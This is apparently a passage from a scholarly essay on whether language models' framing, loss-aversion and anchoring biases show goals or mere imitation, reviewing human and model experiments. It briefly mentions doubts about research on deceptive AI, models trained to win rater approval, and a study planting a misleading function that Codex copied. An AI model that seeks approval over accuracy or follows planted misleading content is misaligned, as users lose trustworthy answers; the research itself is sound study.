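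A third idea is that the model plays a human character. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as software that continues a script as a certain character would. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a chatbot that has agreed to think of an object makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, without ever picking an object. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. (They note that a chatbot could avoid this by writing an object down in a hidden monologue, which many current models could do.) By the same reasoning, a model needn't be cautious or reckless before it reads the disease problem, and the wording would lead it to play a cautious character or a desperate one.

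On this view, the bias belongs to the character the model is playing. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the underlying model has no preferences or goals, and that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down". *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) raises a similar doubt about research on deceptive AI, because models can take on many roles and have no single identity. But Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about models that had only been pretrained, and they say it is unclear how later training affects their account.

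Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, notes that when an actor plays an angry man, the actor's real intention to seem angry explains the performance. If a model has no intentions, something else must explain why treating it as a character with beliefs and wishes predicts its behavior so well. The model might stitch together familiar patterns of human behavior, as in the Surrealists' game in which each player adds to a drawing after seeing only a piece of it. Shevlin thinks this explanation fits models fresh from pretraining, which drift between voices, better than current assistants, which keep a steady personality while they search the web and take in new information.

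The last idea is that a model learns its biases from the people who rate its answers in post-training. If raters prefer the sure option when a question mentions survivors, training will make that answer more likely. The habit would be the model's own, but it might serve to win approval rather than to save lives or money, or it might serve no goal at all. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an argument by the philosopher Raphaël Millière that training on ratings gives models shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, and that they don't really weigh norms.

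### How little a matching bias shows

Every version of the imitation view predicts that models will show human biases on well-known problems. So does the hypothesis that a model has goals and limited means of pursuing them, which is roughly how psychologists explain the biases in people. Finding such a bias in a model is therefore weak evidence for either view.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a bounded agent, meaning one that pursues goals with limited attention and computing power, would show a framing effect with probability 0.8. A pure imitator, with no goals at all, would show it with probability 0.9. Bayes' rule says that the odds after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of these two probabilities:

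odds of agent to imitator = (1/1) × (0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.89 to 1

Someone who started with even odds should now think it 47 percent likely that the model is an agent. Matches on ten different biases would lower that to about 24 percent if they were independent, but all ten would come from the same body of training text, so together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

By the same figures, the absence of a bias gives odds of 2 to 1 for the agent (0.2/0.1), but only because we consider just two hypotheses. A program that merely compares average payoffs shows no bias either. The two hypotheses can also overlap, since a system might learn by imitation and end up with goals. A result helps when it is much more likely under one hypothesis than the other. If an agent would produce it half the time and an imitator one time in ten, even odds become 5 to 1 for the agent.

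### Does learning from people rule out having preferences?

Goldstein and Levinstein answer a more general form of the objection, that language models are "stochastic parrots" that only reproduce statistical patterns. They reply first that the argument may also apply to people, who learn a great deal by picking up patterns too. A student's caution with money, for example, presumably comes partly from years of hearing other people talk about it.

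Shevlin argues that models talk about their feelings because they learned from text in which people do, and that this explains the talk completely, so real feelings would add nothing to the explanation. The argument applies less easily to people, who learn what words like "fear" mean through bodily contact with the world and with each other. Shevlin applies it to what models say about themselves and presents it as a reason for doubt, not a disproof. It extends naturally to choices, because a model's tendency to gamble when options are worded as losses also has a ready explanation in its training text. But explaining how a tendency arose doesn't rule out other things being true of it now.

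Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that a system can learn about the world in order to predict text. Some grasp of physics helps to predict the next word of a physics textbook. Similarly, a model that has to continue thousands of stories about people choosing jobs, treatments and bets will probably do better if it keeps track of what each person values. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite abilities that nobody trained for directly, such as learning a new task from a few examples in a prompt, and evidence from models' internal activity. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. They could then read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7 percent.

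The Othello model also counts against the idea that models only memorize. Every game begins with one of four moves. When the researchers left all the games that began with one of those moves out of the training data, the model played them just as well as the others. Another model, trained on a kind of clock arithmetic, at first memorized its examples and failed on new ones. With more training it found a general method and then dropped what it had memorized. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that some researchers think the Othello model relies on thousands of narrow rules, which would make its success less impressive.

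These replies are evidence against the claim that a model contains only stored sentences, but they are weaker evidence that it has preferences. The Othello experiment tested whether the model made legal moves, and a player can do that without caring who wins. Similarly, a novelist can keep track of a miser's love of money without sharing it. So a model could represent what people value and use this to predict their choices, yet value nothing itself, which is what the role-play account says.

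A better reply is that a preference learned from others can still be one's own. A woman whose parents lost their savings in a bank failure might grow up hearing about it, come to dread losses, and keep her savings in cash, though she has never lost money herself. Her dread is her own even though she learned it from her parents. If people can acquire attitudes to loss this way, then showing that a model's loss aversion came from human text doesn't show that the model isn't loss-averse.

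The critic can accept this and ask what makes the attitude hers. Presumably it is hers because the dread guides what she does in cases her parents never talked about. She turns down a job that pays partly in shares, and she sells a house when prices become unstable. If she said that losing money is terrible but put everything into a friend's restaurant, she would only have learned to repeat what her parents said. By this test, an acquired preference has to guide behavior beyond the cases it was copied from.

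Loss aversion in models does poorly by this standard in the tests so far. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found that models treated gains and losses unequally when rating them one at a time, but not when choosing between gambles and sure amounts. Estimates of λ from the choices ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 means no loss aversion. Most of the models still avoided risk, usually taking the sure amount when the average payoffs were equal. Their ratings may echo the common saying that losses hurt more than gains, while their choices depend on something else. People might fail the same test, because human choices are hardly loss-averse either if the lowest of the three human estimates, 1.07, is right.

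### Predictions that would separate imitation from preference

A model's bias should disappear on unfamiliar problems if it comes from repeating published answers, but persist if it reflects a preference. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested this with judgments about rules. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to keep out noisy pets, and a customer brings a well-trained guide dog or a badly behaved monkey. The researchers wrote new versions of the stories after the training cutoffs of four models, then gave the old and new versions to the models and to 115 people. In the new stories, the models considered both the wording and the purpose of the rule. To the researchers' surprise, people gave the wording slightly less weight in the new stories than in the old ones, and so did all four models.

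Copying people's general habits of judgment can explain that result, since the new stories closely resembled the old ones, but repeating published answers can't. A harder test changes a story's meaning while keeping most of its words. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) used this test on 30 short moral scenarios. In one, a person campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners, and in the altered version the prisoners are rightfully convicted. On a scale from −4 to 4, people's average rating fell from 2.6 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81. Across all the scenarios, the correlation between original and altered ratings was 0.54 for people and 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini.

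This is a clear case of surface imitation, but the other models shifted more than GPT-4o-mini did, and all four are now old. Neither study measured preferences. An equivalent test of attitudes to loss would estimate λ from ordinary gambles and check whether it predicts a model's choices in a setting that few people have written about, such as dividing work between two unreliable machines.

Another test is whether a bias weakens when following it means losing something. Someone with a real preference will give up something to satisfy it, but only so much, whereas a reflex should not depend on the size of the loss. In Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments, the share of answers that followed other people's liking for one of two equally valuable currencies fell from 37.5 percent when this was free to 17 percent when it halved the expected winnings. That looks like a preference being weighed against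 money, but a model that had learned both to copy people and to compare payoffs would behave the same way. A smooth trade-off across many kinds of loss would be harder to explain as two competing habits.

Correcting a model could show whether it is making a mistake or imitating human answers. If an agent wanted fewer deaths but had misread the options, then once told that saving 200 of 600 people means 400 die, it should answer consistently, even in a new story about, say, flooded farms. An imitator might correct that answer but shift again on the next problem. In tests by Bini and colleagues, warning models about the human mistakes backfired, which fits imitation better, at least for the models they tested, which dated from 2024 or earlier. Researchers would also need to offer false corrections, because a model trained to please its raters may accept any correction.

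Persona prompts mainly test the role-play explanation. If the bias belongs to a character the model is playing, it should change when the prompt changes the character. But GPT-4 answered the surgery problem in much the same way whichever clinician it was playing, and telling models to act as investors had little effect on Bini and colleagues' results. Unless a model plays much the same person under every job title, these results are evidence against role play as the source of the bias. Copying could still explain it, because a tendency absorbed from millions of writers could persist under every persona.

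Nunes and colleagues also told models to answer under time pressure. A hurried person has less time to think, but the instruction doesn't reduce a model's computing power, so a model whose judgments shift the way a hurried person's do is probably imitating people. Some models ignored the instruction. The human pattern was clearest in smaller models, and in those models it was much more sensitive to the wording of the prompt than their basic judgments about the rules were.

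## The view that many framing shifts are not errors

Both sides of the debate over whether models have goals usually treat framing effects as mistakes. Some psychologists and philosophers disagree. They argue that the two versions of the disease problem give the reader different information, so a reader who answers them differently may be pursuing the same aim in both. If they are right, many framing effects are not evidence either way about whether people or models have goals.

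### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

A number in a sentence can mean "at least" or "exactly". "You need $20 to get in" means at least $20, while "I have three children" normally means exactly three. "200 people will be saved" can be read either way. Fisher (2020) explains in *Rationalising Framing Effects* that on the "at least" reading, the two sure programs are not equivalent. Program A saves 200 or more people, while under Program C 400 or more die, so 200 or fewer survive.

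Suppose a reader thinks every outcome in those ranges is equally likely. She will expect Program A to save 400 people on average, Program C to save 100, and the gamble to save 200 in both versions. If she only wants to save as many people as possible, she should choose the sure program in the first version and the gamble in the second, as most of the students did.

*Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) describes an experiment from the previous year in which the psychologist David Mandel gave people a close copy of the disease problem, set in a war zone. After choosing, people said whether they had read the number in the sure option as meaning at least, exactly or at most that many. Sixty-four percent answered "at least", 30 percent "exactly" and 6 percent "at most". The framing effect appeared among people who had read the number as a minimum, but not among those who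 had read it as exact. Seventy-six percent of people had picked the better option, given how they themselves had read both. When the sure option gave both numbers (200 saved and 400 not saved), only 24 percent chose "at least", and the wording no longer affected people's choices.

Only 50 people saw the standard wording, and about 15 of them read the number as exact. Those 15 are too few on their own to show that such readers are immune to framing. People were also asked what the number meant after they had chosen, so some may have reported whichever reading justified their choice.

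Mandel's other experiments avoided that problem by stating the reading in the text. The effect disappeared when the sure options included the word "exactly" and was large when they included "at least". But Fisher reports that Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson still found a framing effect with "exactly" in 2013, as did Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin in 2016. Mandel replied that Simmons and Nelson's results didn't differ significantly from his, which is possible when both are noisy. The "at least" reading therefore probably explains part of the framing effect, but not all.

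Mandel and Kelly (2024), in *When Half Is at Least 50%*, looked for the same reading in a task without choices. They told 902 people that an analyst thought it likely that half of 1,000 threatened civilians would survive, or that half would die, and asked for an exact estimate. The average estimate was 554 survivors with the survival wording and the equivalent of 465 survivors with the death wording. When the analyst thought the outcome unlikely, the order reversed, to 424 with the survival wording and 633 with the death wording. This is expected if "half" means "half or more", because if it is unlikely that half or more will survive, then probably fewer than half will.

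The same pattern could arise because "unlikely to survive" sounds like bad news and "unlikely to die" sounds like good news. But Mandel and Kelly also found it in forecasts about how many babies at a hospital would be boys or girls, where neither outcome is bad news. People whose estimates fitted the "at least" reading were no less consistent in their other answers, and in some experiments they were slightly better with numbers, so the reading doesn't seem to come from confusion. The direct evidence for this reading is weaker, because when Mandel and Kelly asked people what "half" meant, the most common answer was "roughly half", and only 19 to 26 percent said "at least half".

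Even if people do read the numbers as minimums, they may be wrong to. Fisher points out that the standard account has always allowed for people picturing the two versions differently, and holds only that they shouldn't. Anyone defending the students has to show that "at least 200" is a correct reading of the sentence in its context. Some linguists hold that "200" conventionally means "at least 200", and that listeners narrow it to "exactly 200" when the context calls for it. Others hold that number words are ambiguous, or that they have no definite sense until the context supplies one.

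The wording of the disease problem gives reasons both for and against reading "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Readers are asked to assume "exact scientific estimates", and a speaker who knew that more than 200 people would live would presumably have said so. But estimates are uncertain, and the sure option leaves out what happens to the other 400 people, while the gamble accounts for everybody. Fisher concludes that the "at least" reading may be justified but that nobody has yet shown it to be. Even if it is unjustified, misjudging how exact a number is would be a smaller error than caring more about 400 deaths than about the loss of 400 lives.

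### Options that mention half of the outcome

If framing effects come from ambiguous numbers, they should disappear when both versions describe their options completely. DeKay and Dou (2024) tested this in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*. A description can mention only the good part of an option's outcome, only the bad part, or both. With two options, there are nine ways to write the gain version and nine ways to write the loss version, which gives 81 possible comparisons. DeKay and Dou ran all of them with 906 people online and 521 students. DeKay (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*. Each person answered four problems, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table shows four of the comparisons from the repeat.

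| Parts of the outcome that the options mention | Chose the gamble, gain wording (%) | Chose the gamble, loss wording (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic version: one part for the sure option, both for the gamble | 24 | 48 | 24 |
| Both parts for both options | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Gain: good part of the sure option, bad part of the gamble. Loss: the reverse | 11 | 82 | 71 |
| Gain: bad part of the sure option, good part of the gamble. Loss: the reverse | 62 | 21 | −41 |

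Experimenters can triple the framing effect or reverse it by choosing what the options mention and what they leave out. Someone who reads only that a gamble has a two-thirds chance of saving nobody has a reason to avoid it and none to take it, so avoiding it is hardly an error.

But a gap of 10 points remained among 477 people even when the descriptions were complete and left nothing for an "at least" reading to fill in. Earlier studies had found no effect under these conditions, but they were small, usually with fewer than 100 participants. DeKay's best explanation is that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", while "200 people will not die" sounds less good than "no people will die". The remaining gap disappeared when a model of the choices included these differences. If the explanation is right, the gap is an ordinary framing effect, since people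 are responding to the tone of a sentence when they already have all the facts.

These results also challenge the parity argument. If human framing effects came entirely from reasonable readings, they would no longer show that an agent can be inconsistent and still have goals. But the 10-point gap is still evidence of inconsistency, and so is Tversky and Kahneman's pair of money gambles, in which most people picked a combination that was worse on any reading of the numbers.

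### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

Two sentences can state the same fact and still tell a listener different things, because speakers don't choose their words at random. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was recently full, so hearing "half empty" gives a listener evidence that the glass was full before. In 2006 the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie called this information leakage. The wording reveals the speaker's reference point, which is the level the speaker treats as normal or expected.

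The idea works best for descriptions of a single feature. A surgeon who says that 10 percent of patients die may be comparing the operation with a much safer one, and a surgeon who says that 90 percent survive may be comparing it with a riskier one. A patient who becomes warier after hearing the first description is using a real clue. In an experiment the clue is false, because experimenters assign the wording at random. But participants don't know that, so it is reasonable for them to rely on a habit that serves people well in conversation.

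The same defense can be made for a model that learned from human conversation, where the choice of words carries information. But while a colleague's choice between two equivalent statistics might justify some extra caution, it surely wouldn't justify a swing as large as GPT-4's on the lung surgery problem. Leakage also explains why people rate one operation more highly better than it explains why they switch from a sure program to a gamble, since the same speaker describes both programs in the same terms and so gives little sign of preferring either. Mandel and Kelly doubt that leakage is the main cause of the effects they found. Those effects were stronger when forecasts gave probabilities as numbers than when they used words such as "likely", even though words reveal more about a speaker's preferences.

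### Agamemnon's two descriptions

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends the more radical view that a person can rationally value the same act differently under two descriptions, even while knowing that both descriptions fit it. In Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*, the Greek fleet is stuck in port, and a prophet says that the goddess Artemis will release the wind only if Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. Agamemnon prefers obeying Artemis to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter, though he knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act.

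Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. An ordinary preference cycle involves at least three options, but Agamemnon has only two, killing Iphigenia or refusing, and he ranks killing her above refusing under one description and below it under the other. Bermúdez thinks this can be reasonable when a situation involves several values, each description brings out a different one, and the person can neither ignore any of them nor combine them into an overall judgment. He also thinks the ability to see an option under different descriptions has everyday uses. Someone trying to save money, for instance, may resist a purchase by seeing it as a setback to buying a house.

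Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, object that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. On their view, Agamemnon likes one aspect of the killing, that it obeys the goddess, and hates another, that the victim is his daughter. Similarly, a buyer can like a car's size and dislike its price without having two rankings of the car. Agamemnon's anguish shows that the two aspects are hard to weigh against each other. Weisel and Zultan accept that a description can change how someone perceives an aspect of an outcome, and that some of these effects don't break down into separate trade-offs.

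Their objection seems right about Agamemnon at the moment he acts, since he has to do one thing or the other. It is less convincing about the days before, when he might sincerely judge the act differently each time he returned to it. Either way, the dispute has little bearing on the disease problem, because Bermúdez doesn't defend the classic laboratory effects, in which people usually fail to notice that the descriptions match and change their answers once someone points it out.

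A model would be in Agamemnon's position only if it saw both descriptions together, recognized that they described the same act, and still valued the act differently under each, for reasons it could give. Tests that present the descriptions in separate conversations can't show this. Bini and colleagues put both versions of their gamble in one prompt, but they told the models to treat them as separate, and a choice between sums of money involves no conflict of values.

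### The same defense for language models

The philosopher David Thorstad extends these arguments to machines in *Cognitive bias in large language models*. He starts from the idea that a model shows a cognitive bias if its behavior would be a bias in a person, so any good excuse for a person should also work for a model. He applies this reasoning to three reported biases.

One example is the Wason selection task, in which four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven. The player must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an ace on one side has a two on the other. The logical answer is the ace and the seven, since only an ace paired with something other than a two would break the rule. Fewer than 10 percent of people choose that pair, and many turn the ace and the two instead. In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that turning the ace and the two is a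 sensible way to find out whether two uncommon things go together. To check whether a restaurant's oysters make people ill, for example, it is more useful to ask the few sick people what they ate than to question everyone who feels fine. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found that Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, also tended to turn the two. It gave the logical answer at most about half the time, and at most 20 percent of the time in many conditions. After five rounds of training on the logical answers, its choices moved substantially toward them, which Thorstad takes as a sign that it could follow either interpretation of the task.

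The next case concerns availability bias, the tendency to judge things common because they come to mind easily. Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of drug pairs into five categories, one of which, "no interaction", made up 85 percent of the data. They then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and argued that an unbiased model, knowing nothing about the drugs, should choose each category 20 percent of the time. GPT-3 chose "no interaction" far more often than that. Thorstad replies that the model had learned that most pairs don't interact and was right to use this when it had no other information. The 20 percent standard is also arbitrary. If Lin and Ng had merged their four kinds of interaction into one category, the same reasoning would have set the unbiased rate for "no interaction" at 50 percent.

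This reply is convincing about the direction of the error but less so about its size. According to Lin and Ng's scores, GPT-3 chose "no interaction" for about 72 percent of the blanked descriptions after training on the full data set. As Thorstad notes, that is below the true share. But after only 100 training examples, GPT-3 chose it for about 98 percent, which is more than the data would justify unless those 100 examples were unusual.

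In the last case, Jones and Steinhardt placed a misleading function before a programming task, and Codex copied its stray line. Thorstad points out that the function was relevant, because it had the same name as the one Codex had to write and often began with the first lines of a correct solution. Programmers rarely plant false leads in their own files, so it is reasonable for a model trained on ordinary code to treat what it finds there as help. He adds that using a clue is a bias only if one uses it too much, which Jones and Steinhardt didn't show. They do offer some evidence of overuse, however, because Codex copied the line even though the prompt also described what the program should do and gave examples of correct results that the line contradicted.

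Thorstad also makes a more general argument, based on a remark by Dasgupta and colleagues. If people and models are built very differently and still give the same odd answer, it would be more surprising if both had made the same mistake than if both were responding sensibly to the same problem. This would be a strong argument if models had developed independently of people. But they learned from human text, which is the basis of the imitation objection, so a shared mistake isn't surprising.

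Thorstad doesn't claim that every bias can be excused. In an earlier version of *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Thorstad (2024) discussed a study in which Alaina Talboy and Elizabeth Fuller gave models the disease problem. He accepted that there was good evidence for the framing effect and called it undesirable. The current version leaves framing for future work. So the most developed defense of models against charges of bias does not cover framing, the bias at the center of the argument about goals.

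His examples do give a reason to be careful with overall scores. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, found that the answers of 45 models matched a known bias in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of cases. A match shows that an answer resembles a typical human one, but not that the answer is unreasonable. Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models*, criticize tests of models for often borrowing one kind of set-up from psychology, although the set-up affects how well people do.

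### Numbers that carry no information

Random anchors are the hardest case for this approach. Many other anchors are informative. For example, a house's asking price is evidence of its value, so a buyer can reasonably offer more when the price is higher. Thorstad therefore counts anchoring as a bias only when the number is arbitrary or has more influence than it deserves. He agrees that nobody has a good reason to start an estimate from a number spun on a wheel of fortune.

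A defender could say that people assume an experimenter wouldn't mention a number for no reason. This explanation may work when the number simply appears in a question, but not when people watch a wheel spin to produce it. The human evidence fits this fairly well, since anchoring is weaker or absent when the number is random. But it doesn't always disappear, as the human dice experiment showed. Jev's sentences also rose with the dice roll, although the prompt made clear where the number came from. The effect is small, but the roll carried no information that could explain it. An agent with goals could still show this effect, but a defender would have to count it as a mistake.

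### How models read the numbers

Models might read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", which would explain why Llama 4 Maverick switched almost completely between the two wordings, something no human group does. A reader who always took the numbers as minimums and always wanted the most expected survivors would switch every time, because the sure program would beat the gamble in one version and lose to it in the other. People might switch less often only because they differ in how they read the sentence. If prospect theory is the right explanation instead, the model's switching looks like an exaggerated human bias.

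Some other results are compatible with this explanation. Payne found that the effect disappeared in GPT-4o and o3 when the options appeared as bare mathematics, where numbers are normally exact. When Zhang and colleagues gave the chance of not succeeding as 40 percent, models became more cautious, as expected if they read this as "at least 40 percent". But a simple reaction to negative words would produce the same results. Jev's results are harder to reconcile with the explanation, because loss wording made it more likely to gamble on the original problem but less likely on a rewritten one.

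These experiments recorded what the models chose, but not how they interpreted the numbers. Researchers could easily use Mandel's method to find out, by adding "exactly" or "at least" to the sure options, or stating both numbers, and seeing whether the gap closes. They could also ask what "200" means in a separate conversation, so that the model couldn't adjust its interpretation to fit a choice it had already made. If "exactly" closed the gap, a single aim, saving the most people, would explain the model's answers to both versions. If the gap stayed at 60 or 70 points with every number exact and every outcome stated, the model would be responding to the wording itself, and far more strongly than the people in DeKay's experiment, whose gap under those conditions was 10 points.

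## Where the biases of language models come from

The versions of the imitation objection differ on whether a model copies people's choices, published experiments, a character, or its raters' tastes. They predict different results when researchers change what a model reads, how they train it, or its internal activity.

### Copying what people reportedly did

Yechiam and Tarabeih tested copying directly by telling OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B how people behave and recording what the models chose. The first experiment used Tenits and Tanas, two invented currencies that exchange one for one. In half of the sessions, the prompt added that people prefer 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits over 28 Tanas, and so on. In the other half, it swapped the names. The model then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances. A session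 followed the stated preference if the model took the sure amount in the popular currency but not in the other. When the sure amount was 10, taking it did not reduce the expected winnings. When the sure amount was 5, taking it halved them, and fewer than half as many sessions followed the stated preference.

People might have some unstated reason to like Tenits, so the models weren't necessarily wrong to follow them. The second experiment removed this justification by changing the prompt to say that people prefer 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone would when the currencies are worth the same. The models favored Tenits about as strongly as before, and in every session GPT-4o's written reply treated the choices as a sign that people like Tenits better. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that models copy the surface of human behavior without working out what it reveals. But the prompt introduced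 the examples by saying of the two currencies that people "tend to treat them differently". A cooperative human reader would probably also take the examples to illustrate a liking for Tenits, since there would otherwise be little point in mentioning them. The experiment had no human group to check this.

In the third experiment, the models read about a fictitious study and then accepted or rejected coin tosses that would win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. In one version of the study, most participants were loss-averse, and 60 percent turned down a toss that would win $6 or lose $5. In the other version, most were gain-seeking, and 65 percent accepted even a toss that would win or lose $6. The study's stated sample size was either 43 or 10,583. In the fourth experiment, the models instead read the abstract of one of the three real meta-analyses that disagree about human loss aversion before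 choosing. The table gives the models' own λ.

| What the model read first | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse study, 10,583 people | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Loss-averse study, 43 people | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| Gain-seeking study, 10,583 people | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Gain-seeking study, 43 people | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Abstract reporting a human λ of 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting a human λ of 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

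The size of the fictitious study made no significant difference. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this shallow copying, because a result from 43 people could easily be due to chance. A careful reader would give the small study less weight, but still some.

With no abstract, GPT-4o had a λ of 1.09. The abstract reporting strong loss aversion raised this to 1.79, and the paper's full text raised it to 1.52, even though the paper presents loss aversion as a bias that costs people money. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that research on biases can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. A model that read that people weigh losses almost twice as heavily as gains, and then chose that way, was partly following instructions. The control group had neither an abstract nor this instruction, so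 the rise from 1.09 to 1.79 combines the effects of both. The third experiment had no such instruction, and there GPT-4o's answers shifted much less and Qwen's much more. When GPT-4o judged all the coin tosses at once instead of one by one, the reported behavior affected its answers only where the gain and the loss were equal, so copying that behavior didn't lower its expected payoff.

All four experiments put the human behavior in the prompt, whereas the imitation objection is mainly about training. The control group, whose prompts left that behavior out, is more informative about training. GPT-4o was barely loss-averse there, and Qwen leaned toward gain seeking, although their pretraining text must have repeated many times that losses weigh about twice as much as gains. If published findings shaped a model's choices simply by being in that text, both models should have been clearly loss-averse.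 The experiments therefore support the idea that models copy people's choices, at least when the prompt describes them. For loss aversion, they count against the idea that models repeat published results from memory. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

### Remembering the experiments

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose tested whether the framing effect comes from memory of the disease problem by comparing the textbook story with an invented one about logistics failures. When the prompt did not mention an experiment, gpt-oss-120B took the sure option nearly every time under both wordings, and the gap between them was 2 points on either story. When the prompt named the framing effect, the gap was 62 points on the textbook story and 79 on the invented one. Bose rules out memory as the explanation because a model that remembered the textbook figures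 would have shown the larger gap on the textbook story.

The model may still have learned what framing experiments are supposed to show and reproduced that result when it could identify the experiment. That would combine two versions of the imitation objection, with the model using published accounts to play a typical participant. Consistent with this, the effect reversed when the prompt also described the model as skeptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others. The model then gambled more often under gain wording, by 32 points on the textbook story and 46 on the invented one. This favors the role-play account for gpt-oss-120B, although GPT-4's answers to the surgery problem had hardly changed from one simulated clinician to another. The description may also have worked as an instruction to do the unexpected.

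Bose used only one story of each kind and did not try a false label, such as calling the framing problem an anchoring study, which would show whether the model responds to the name or to the problem. A model can shift without a label, as Chandramouli and Gernand's six models did, and three of the four stories in that study had nothing to do with disease.

The same set of experiments also shows the effect of remembering a particular study, Solomon Asch's conformity test, which asks a person to match the lengths of lines after several others have all given the same wrong answer. When the prompt named Asch's experiment and described the model as warm and cooperative, Llama 3.3 70B went along with the wrong majority in 46 percent of trials. The figure fell to 4 percent when strings of made-up symbols replaced the lines, whereas framing effects showed no comparable drop.

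Models also show anchoring on new questions. For *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, DeepSeek-R1 drafted questions, and people kept 100 whose answers they could verify but that common models did not know. Anchors had a clear effect on 22 to 61 percent of the questions, depending on the model. Of the eleven models, the two trained to reason at length had the lowest rates and the smallest model had the highest. Relevant anchors affected GPT-4o on 37 percent of questions, and unrelated numbers, such as where a slot machine stopped, affected it on 13 percent. Memorized answers can't explain these results, but choosing questions that models can't answer creates the same conditions in which Bose found anchoring.

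*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) varied the anchors in the wheel-of-fortune question and reworded it to ask about the share of Asian or French-speaking countries in the United Nations instead of African ones. It left the original question out of its rankings because the models might have seen it in pretraining. Six small open models mostly shifted toward the anchor, though by very different amounts. Some of them, such as GPT-2, had no post-training, which suggests that a model can acquire this bias without human raters.

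### Before and after instruction tuning

Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good responses. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate the model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict those ratings, and further training adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings.

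*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after these stages on three biases. The first was the decoy effect, tested with thousands of generated questions about frying pans, phones, cars and houses at realistic prices. The second was the certainty effect. Many people prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000, but when both chances are multiplied by four, they prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000. The third was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logical validity by whether its conclusion sounds true.

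Their score is the share of answers that a bias would favor in the test version of a question, minus the share in a control version. Zero means no bias, and a negative score means a shift opposite to people's. The table leaves out a second measure of belief bias, which followed the same pattern.

| Model | Post-training | Certainty effect | Belief bias | Decoy for the cheaper option | Decoy for the dearer option |
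|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci) | None | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instructions | 0.24 | 0.19 | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instructions and RLHF | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| T5 | None | 0.09 | −0.03 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Instructions | 0.29 | 0.26 | −0.03 | 0.24 |

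The certainty effect and belief bias were stronger after tuning in all three families. The decoy results are mixed, partly because Flan-T5 already chose the more expensive product nearly every time without a decoy, so adding one could hardly increase that share. GPT-4 had the strongest decoy effect of any model, with a score of 0.38 for the more expensive option, but it has no public untuned version to compare it with.

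Tuning on people's instructions and ratings may create a bias in some models and only reveal one in others. A low score before tuning doesn't mean that a model had no bias, because a model that ignores the options can't be swayed by them. GPT-3, for example, picked the last option almost every time, whatever it was. When the researchers first showed the untuned Mistral a few examples of the answer format, its score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's. The other untuned models' scores stayed low even with examples. OpenAI has also not published everything that distinguishes its three models, so the rise from 0.24 to 0.67 may not be entirely due to RLHF. Itzhak and colleagues left open where the biases come from.

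### Exchanging the tuning data

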